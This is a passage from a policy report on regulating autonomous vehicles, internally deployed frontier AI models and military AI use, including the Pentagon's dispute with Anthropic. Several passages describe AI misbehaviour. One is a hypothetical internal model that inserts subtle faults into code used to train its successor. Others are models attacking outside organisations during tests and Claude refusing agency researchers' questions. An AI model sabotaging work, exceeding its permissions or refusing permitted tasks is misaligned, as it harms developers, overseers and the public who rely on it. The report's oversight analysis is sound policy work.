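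Detailed reports and permits did not guarantee that regulators could see what happened in the Cruise case. The car had recorded the whole collision, but Cruise held the recording. The DMV discovered that its account was incomplete because a second agency had also received information, which is a good reason to make companies report to more than one body.

### Robotaxis in Austin and chauffeurs in California

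Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles and did not require a state permit like California's. Several Democratic legislators had asked Tesla to wait until a stricter law took effect in September. The governor signed that law two days before the launch.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been promising a June start since January, so the launch's timing just ahead of the new Texas law may not have been strategic. The law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service, which they do largely by certifying that their vehicles meet the legal requirements. Texas can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but it checks much less than California does before a service begins.

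Tesla went further in September 2026 with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Federal standards were written for cars with these controls. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but Tesla certified that the Cybercab complied with the standards. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification on 3 September, the day the Cybercab service began. In its opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency estimated the number of vehicles at 1,000 and said it would consider how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. On 9 October it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones.

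In California, Tesla still had only the first permit in February 2026, and the DMV said it had not applied for another. Its Bay Area "robotaxis" have human drivers who use Full Self-Driving, so the state treats the service as a chauffeur company. That was still its status in early December, according to *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), on the Tesla enthusiasts' site Teslarati.

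Musk has often blamed California's rules for the delay. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters of Tesla that "regulators are ready, and they are not". Tesla's missing test miles support Smith's view. California has held up Tesla's driverless service simply by requiring an application that the company has not made, so it has not had to take anything away from passengers.

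### Europe's provisional approval

European authorities must approve a driver-assistance system before anyone can use it on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. Existing EU rules did not cover all its functions, so the RDW used an exemption for new technology. The approval is provisional and applied at first only in the Netherlands, though other member states can choose to accept it.

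TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed by late November, and that a committee of national experts might vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Germany supports it, but France objects to the system in its present form.

Tesla pushed hard for this outcome. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, says the company pressed the RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a €365,000 invoice. The RDW proposed a less thorough review, though it says it assesses every manufacturer "objectively and independently". Seven traffic researchers told Reuters that Tesla had too little data to compare crash rates. Tesla owners in countries that didn't yet have the product also lobbied for it,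 writing to transport ministries in Sweden and Norway and filling the French minister's page with comments. Norway's road authority replied that it doesn't approve systems because they are popular.

Officials still won a concession. Drivers could originally set the software to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. After Germany objected, Tesla asked the RDW to reduce this to 10 per cent, which it approved on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Sweden's transport administration had wanted Tesla to remove the option entirely.

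The provisional approval would also end without a new case against a popular product. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority. This would disrupt fairly light use. Dutch officials said in June that almost 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, or some 600 kilometres each.

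A vote in favour would be harder to undo. The ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a letter from a road safety group, points out that the European Commission would then have to propose changes to the general rules. One company's exemption could therefore settle how the EU regulates other carmakers' systems. The committee meets behind closed doors. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed.

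### Does a large fleet deter regulators?

Operating at scale has not kept regulators away. Tesla has the largest fleet, but NHTSA secured a recall of about 2 million of its cars and later opened an investigation into 2.9 million. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" even though the company was providing half a million trips a week.

The claim works better as an explanation of how severe the remedy is. Cruise, with a few hundred cars, lost its whole driverless service, while Waymo, with thousands, lost its freeway service. Tesla, with millions, had to adjust its software, but none of the three recalls required it to switch the feature off.

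Other differences between the companies explain much of this pattern. Tesla's customers sit at the wheel and can intervene. Cruise had misled the DMV, which could suspend its permits at once, whereas NHTSA has no permit to suspend. If a manufacturer refuses a recall, NHTSA has to go through a formal process and may have to prove the defect in court, so a software fix that Tesla accepts within two weeks is attractive to the agency at any fleet size. Comparing Cruise with Waymo is fairer because the DMV dealt with both. But the DMV cited incidents on freeways when it restricted Waymo, and it had written rules for narrower restrictions since the Cruise case.

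The money at stake may have protected Tesla more than the number of cars did. Owners had paid thousands of dollars for Full Self-Driving. If NHTSA had tried to make Tesla withdraw it in 2023 and Tesla had owed each owner $10,000, the refunds would have totaled about $3.6 billion. Tesla would have had a strong reason to fight that in court, and its customers would have lost something they had bought.

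The Cybercab could show whether NHTSA will order a more drastic remedy. Tesla can correct speeding in school zones with a software update, but it can't add a brake pedal that way. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab needs one, Tesla will have to rebuild the cars, take them off the road or win an exemption. For now, about 1,000 cars are involved, most of them held by Tesla. In November, Tesla opened sales to "select customers", according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026), so a later order would also affect private owners.

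## Internal deployment: models used only inside the developer

People outside a developer cannot watch a model that only its staff use, as they can watch a Waymo or a Cybercab on the street. Every model that reaches the public first goes through this stage, called internal deployment, and some may never be released. California, New York and the European Union have rules that touch on internal deployment. Those rules mostly require the developer to describe what it is doing, and it may have built its next model by the time a regulator reads the description.

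### What a model can do before its release

Inside a developer, a model can write software, run experiments, analyse the results and prepare data for training the next model. If it does this well, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable, and can then help build its own successor. The end point would be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, places the industry one stage earlier, with AI doing most of the work under human supervision.

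*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public release, because a company's internal choices decide which products will exist and how soon. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, but for internal research they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs and use other models. An employee who gives it careless or malicious instructions could therefore do more damage than a customer could.

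Internal use can also affect the public directly. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan to have Grok, the model built by his company xAI, go through every post and video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match them to users. This would affect those users even if xAI had never released Grok.

### The developers' own figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen about eightfold.

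The company reported these numbers itself, and lines of code measure volume, not usefulness. The numbers are also hard to compare over time. Kwon and Casper cite a late-2025 statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90 per cent of internal code. The later figure is not clearly higher, so the two probably count different things.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

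The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

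The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attribute much of the increase to help from AI. But they worked at Anthropic's invitation, using its internal data and interviews with its staff. Their estimate also doesn't cover harder judgements, such as which problems are worth working on.

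### Why rules about products miss internal use

Product law usually takes effect when a company sells something. Kwon and Casper found that the AI laws and bills of 2025 partly followed this pattern. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system that doesn't comply, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that used its model only internally could therefore ignore the request without breaching the ban.

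Rules that mention internal use still need to distinguish research, which legislators mostly want to leave alone, from ordinary operation, but using a model to help build its successor is both.

Assessments at a fixed date also work poorly for internal models. They suit products that change in numbered versions, but a company can retrain an internal model on its own code every day, connect it to new tools and copy it into variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. A series of open-weight releases can add up in the same way, but outsiders can see each release.

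The lack of information is probably the hardest problem to fix. An agency normally establishes that a company falls under its rules and then demands documents. With an internal model, the facts needed to establish this, such as the computing power used in training, are in documents the agency can't yet demand. Legislators have chosen to allow this secrecy, while requiring much closer inspection of other industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

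The gap in scope may be smaller than the wording suggests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. A regulator could therefore try reading the word broadly, as the Commerce Department did with "export" in June 2026. But the department was acting against a publicly known model, and a regulator may not know that an internal one exists.

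### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical on internal use and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers internal use less directly. It applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models actually used internally in the EU, though nobody has tested this reading.

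| Law | In force | Duties that reach internal use | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers risks from internal use; review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside; send the state a confidential summary every quarter; report critical incidents within 15 days | No register of developers; the state gets summaries, not test data |
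| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same framework, review and summaries; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register with the state and renew every two years | Covers only models with a link to New York; the register lists developers, not their internal models; no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Signatories of the code assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | The detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market; the developer decides whether a change is material |

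Neither state law defines "extensively", so a developer could reasonably conclude either that a trial by 50 engineers counts or that it doesn't. Kwon and Casper suggest setting a limit on the total computing power used to run the model. Officials could check this more easily, but it might not match the risk very well.

A quarterly summary is also slow for this industry. Anthropic released new versions of its Mythos model about every ten weeks between April and November 2026. If it replaces its internal models at a similar pace, a model that staff start using early in a quarter may already have helped build its replacement by the time California receives the summary.

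The developer also controls what goes into the summary. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal safety rules. He takes this as a sign that a developer will, if necessary, give the state one document and run itself by another. Having both doesn't prove that the company is hiding anything, because a legal filing and a working policy have different readers. But a regulator that sees only the filing can't tell how far the two differ. SB 53 also protects employees who report risks, and their reports may reveal more than the summaries do, if employees are willing to risk their careers.

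None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission before using a model internally.

### How long the chance to intervene may last

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in April 2025 that the opportunity for policy "may be closing soon". They argue that developers have a commercial incentive to automate AI research, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive workers, and the first company to do so can improve its models faster and extend its lead. That company would also have less reason to show rivals its best model, and might release less. Regulators would then find it harder to intervene, because the company would be more powerful and outsiders would know less about it. In the worst case they describe, a company accumulates enough power unnoticed to disrupt democratic institutions.

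The warning relied partly on executives' forecasts, which proved too early. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, his company reported that the share in its own codebase was "more than 80 per cent". Developers have also kept selling their best models, because they need the income. New versions of Claude and GPT continued to reach paying customers through most of 2026.

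More recently, some of the newest models have stayed inside their developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. Both companies gave safety as the reason, whereas Stix and colleagues had expected the motive to be competition. Even when a company postpones a release for safety, only its staff can examine the newest model, and the company may go on using it for its own work.

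The duties in California and the EU took effect after the warning, and New York's do not start until January 2027, so there was still time to act in April 2025. But the new laws give officials information about internal models and little power to stop anyone from using them. If Stix and colleagues are right about the advantage that automation brings, officials will find it harder to gain that power over a company that has pulled well ahead.

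### Can a hidden deployment be a fait accompli?

A hidden internal deployment is not a fait accompli in the ordinary sense, because the developer can't force a choice on a regulator until someone finds out about it. The earlier model of secret use assumed that discovery would almost certainly lead to a rollback.

Internal deployment can become a fait accompli when the regulator finds out late. Suppose a company uses model A for six months to build model B, and an agency then learns that A has been inserting subtle faults into the code it writes. The agency can order the company to stop using A without disrupting the public, who never used it. But the company has already used A's code to train B. If A accounts for a third of the harm still to come and B for the rest, withdrawing A prevents only that third, while the same order on the first day of A's use would have prevented all of it.

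The agency could also order the company to stop using B, since both models run on servers the company controls. That would be much more disruptive, because B may be the product the company is about to sell or the system its security team now relies on. Whatever the order covers, the staff will still remember the techniques A helped them find. The agency has lost the chance to examine A before it influenced anything else.

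The company is the main party that depends on the model, but others have a stake in it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, notes that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes on 30 November, which forces index funds to buy the shares. Savers who have never used Claude may therefore lose money if a regulator stops the company's research. Officials who worry about China may also object to this, since Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. There are fewer investors and security officials than users of a popular product, but they have easier access to ministers.

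Developers use models internally because the models are useful, and they would do so even if no law were expected. There is little sign that they keep models internal to limit a regulator's options, so this is drift in the sense used at the start of this report. Kwon and Casper worry that the law could turn this drift into a deliberate strategy, because rules that apply mainly to release give companies a reason to keep their most capable systems internal.

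OpenAI has shown that a developer can halt internal work quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that later that month it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Nobody outside the company lost a service in any of these pauses. Because OpenAI chose their timing and scope, they are better evidence that an internal rollback is practical than that a regulator could impose one.

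Some internal activity in 2026 became known only because models attacked outside organisations during tests or training. KTVU's list includes a case that Google disclosed four months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

### Waiting periods and a power to block

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should be able to have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). On 30 November he went further, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that developers would have to assess the risks every time they start building a new model or try to deploy one internally. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi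 News, 2026), the authorities could use a defined procedure to stop a model's internal training and use, as well as its release, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a version of this wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

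Staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the developer loses only the extra work the new model would have made possible. If the new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster, the developer loses the equivalent of 2.8 days' work at the old speed in a 14-day wait, and 18 in a 90-day wait. If it triples their speed, the losses are 28 and 180 days' work. A waiting period therefore sets the developer back most after a sudden jump in ability, which is also when evaluators would most need the time.

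Anthropic is asking for a legally required wait four to six times as long as the one it sets itself, so it doesn't seem to be hoping that legislators will copy its own rule, as a company that sets one early might. The request is easier for Anthropic to make because its rivals would have to observe the longer wait too.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either step. Outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new one. The best evidence for the delay is a document Anthropic filed before its share sale, which mentions postponing a training run "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. The 14-day rule has no similar evidence behind it, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The distinction is often unclear, since work that makes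 a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. It would base these thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can measure perplexity before any release, so such a threshold could cover internal models. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because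 they come from its internal code.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a design that is easier to check. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to appear in more capable models. The rule would cover versions saved during training, so that a company could not put a nearly finished model to work before the period began. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early.

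The hash would prove which model the developer registered and when, but an auditor would also need records of what the company's computers had run to know whether staff used it too soon. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, outsiders with access like an employee's, could check those records. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and OpenAI has promised to, but thezvi writes that neither company has yet given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

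## The US executive branch: military AI before legislation

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. By the spring of 2026, its analysts were using the model in a war with Iran. Congress had still not decided whether a language model may control a lethal weapon, or what rules apply when a model sorts through intelligence. Congress is the regulator in this case, and the administration deploying the models would have to obey its rules.

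### How a deployment gets ahead of Congress

Agencies usually pay for new software with money that Congress has already granted for broader purposes, without asking for a vote on each purchase, and use it for anything existing law allows. Each step towards regular use gives Congress more to undo. A contract gives the supplier income to defend, and putting a model on a classified network takes security checks and engineering work that nobody wants to repeat. Staff also change how they work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to look at any work that the team hasn't put through AI at least once.

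Stopping a deployment also takes more votes than refusing to approve it. Suppose 55 per cent of each chamber wants to end a deployment that the president favours. In the House that is 239 of 435 members. They can pass a ban, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members if all of them vote, so the deployment continues. If the law had required Congress to approve the system first, the same 239 members could have stopped it by voting no.

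### The contracts and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It was the first developer to put an advanced model on the government's classified networks. The military also used Claude through Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. According to a BBC report, reprinted as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other models then helped with tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

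Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defence Department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". The dispute grew after the company raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Defence officials began to doubt whether Claude would work as expected during an operation.

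The two sides describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company did allow weapons development, as well as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState is a conservative site with little reason to flatter Anthropic, so its version is probably more accurate.

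The phrase "all lawful purposes" matters most where Congress has written no rule. The government can lawfully buy commercial data, collect footage from public cameras and keep the mortgage applications it receives. If no statute forbids using a model to combine these into a file on each citizen, the clause arguably permits it. If Congress banned the practice, the clause would automatically stop permitting it, whichever company supplied the model. Limits set by an unelected supplier apply sooner, but they last only as long as the supplier insists on them.

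The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), officials said that what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon has many grey areas, and that they could not argue each case with a private company. That is a good reason to prefer public rules to a supplier's policy, but a weaker reason to let the department write those rules alone.

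The limits can't have been the whole problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts don't allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This is the company's summary, and it doesn't explain who decides what "direct" means. OpenAI may have accepted the department's judgement on such questions, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep its own.

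### One company, two laws and two courts

On 27 February 2026, the day after Dario Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated it a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

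| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation on 26 March | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |
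| What followed | A permanent injunction | The order still bound contractors in November; Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

The early rulings differed partly because the judges worried about different harms. Lin thought the punishment was probably unlawful and that the company had received no notice or chance to respond. The appeals judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but the ban stayed in force in the meantime.

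In August Lin ruled that section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier's good-faith enforcement of its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

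The appeals court's September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that a person may manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this deliberately when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so they are weak evidence of urgent danger.

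The department had also skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the court held that this was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out that the department could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. That would have ended the department's own purchases without forcing contractors to drop Claude from their defence work.

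Anthropic told the full court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

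A victory there would come late, because the department had moved most of its work to other suppliers by the time of the September ruling. A court could lift the ban on contractors, but it is unlikely to make the department buy Claude again. The designation therefore worked much like a fait accompli against the courts, though the department may have hurried only because it distrusted the product.

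Other parts of the government have remained willing to work with Anthropic. On 1 December the company made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). For part of June, the administration had used export controls to keep Anthropic's newest models offline, so its policy towards the company has varied between departments and over time.

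### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth's deadline fell in late August. The department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" on 5 October, 220 days after his order and more than five weeks late.

The transition had been slow from the start. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic tools used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing replacements on classified systems. On 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90 per cent complete and all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including for operations against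 Iran.

The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some were contractors who may have had a stake in the old arrangement. Michael had an obvious interest in reporting a smooth transition. The department issued its statement only after the BBC asked about continued use, which settles part of the disagreement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

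Part of the difficulty was that the department had relied on a single supplier, which Michael called a mistake. It has since signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also said that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir wants to keep the Pentagon's business, but no public evidence contradicts him.

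Reliance on AI also varied. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, because the department's general AI platform couldn't run agents or connect to email. Staff who used only that platform stood to lose less than Maven's analysts.

Contractors moved faster than the department. Capital Brief reported within days that defence technology companies were replacing Claude. Most could switch to another commercial model without the approvals that a classified system needs, and they risked losing their contracts if they delayed.

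The deployment was reversible, since the department could have switched Claude off on the first night, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But analysts in a war would then have lost a tool before they had another. The department took seven months to find a substitute, even though the defence secretary wanted the model gone and had direct authority over the people using it. Congress would have to work through those same people, perhaps against the secretary's wishes.

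Hegseth replaced a supplier, while a Congress worried about surveillance or targeting would want to end a use of AI, whoever supplied the model. This could be simpler, because analysts can obey a rule against a particular task without removing any software. But switching suppliers wouldn't get around such a rule, so staff would have to go back to doing the work by hand. Having several suppliers makes ending a use harder in one respect, because the department can now turn to a competitor, whereas in 2025 a single company's refusal could hold up a use of AI on classified networks.

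### Asking Congress first

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the government functions most open to abuse, then approve individual systems by statute before the government deploys them. His candidates for these "Protected Use Cases" are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country.

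O'Keefe argues that a president who wants to do something illegal now needs the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, who have their own views, a duty to obey the law and a fear of prosecution. An AI system could do the work of a whole department and be built to obey. The Senate confirms the heads of departments because they have so much power, and O'Keefe thinks the design of such a system would matter at least as much.

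Detailed rules written in advance would not be enough, in his view, because Congress can't foresee every design choice, and a capable system can find gaps in any statute. Judging one proposed system is easier than writing rules for all of them. The process would run as follows:

1. Congress funds the development and testing of prototypes, which need no approval.
2. The administration submits a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what.
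3. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law allowing that system, perhaps with an expiry date or a limit on scale that it can later raise.
4. The default ban continues to apply to every other system.

Officials who deliberately broke the ban and suppliers who deliberately helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would also pre-approve low-risk classes of AI, such as systems built for a single task. A new Congressional AI Research Office would advise members, with separate majority and minority staff and secure computers for examining classified systems.

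Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, the limit on scale would have Congress allow more as it learned more. The default ban would also solve the problem of votes, because the administration would need a majority to start deployment and its opponents would no longer need two-thirds to stop it. But Congress would first have to enact the ban, probably over the objections of a president who could veto it. O'Keefe also doesn't discuss systems already in use. If the ban applied to them at once, agencies would face the same rush to find substitutes. If it exempted them, agencies would have a reason to deploy as much as possible before it passed.

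### Speed, secrecy and the president's powers

Congress is slow, and the models change quickly. Michael said that the leading supplier changes every month, "maybe every week". O'Keefe would let Congress authorise routine changes, such as security fixes, in advance. But his proposals would name the models that power a system, so replacing Claude with another company's model in a protected use might well have needed a new vote. A department could then be stuck for months with a supplier it no longer trusted.

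O'Keefe considers congressional gridlock the strongest objection. He replies that transforming the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. This shows that doing nothing is dangerous, but not that Congress would judge the systems well. Under a default ban, a deadlocked Congress would in effect prohibit every protected use, including valuable ones. Pre-approving low-risk systems would reduce that damage but not eliminate it.

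A public statute describing a system's safeguards and limits could help the people the system is meant to catch. Congress could put those details in a classified annex to a bill, as it already does when funding secret programmes, and members could read them in secure rooms. The greater difficulty is that few members would have the time or knowledge to judge what they read, which is why O'Keefe wants a specialist office.

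The argument from presidential authority is strongest on the battlefield. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and concern for that authority made the appeals court reluctant to interfere in April. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the department can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But he is objecting to limits set by a private company, and Congress has a much better claim to set them. In its early years it fixed the number of troops and their daily rations, and the Posse Comitatus Act already forbids the regular military to enforce domestic law without express authorisation.

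O'Keefe avoids most of this dispute by listing only domestic functions. His rule would cover much of what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance, but not Maven's work on targets in Iran or an autonomous weapon used abroad.

### Money and classified information

Congress can also withhold money by adding a line to its annual spending laws that forbids using the funds for a particular purpose. That limit would bind the department whichever supplier it used, and under the Antideficiency Act federal employees may not spend more than Congress has granted. A president who vetoes a spending bill loses the rest of the money in it, so this kind of limit is harder to veto than a separate ban.

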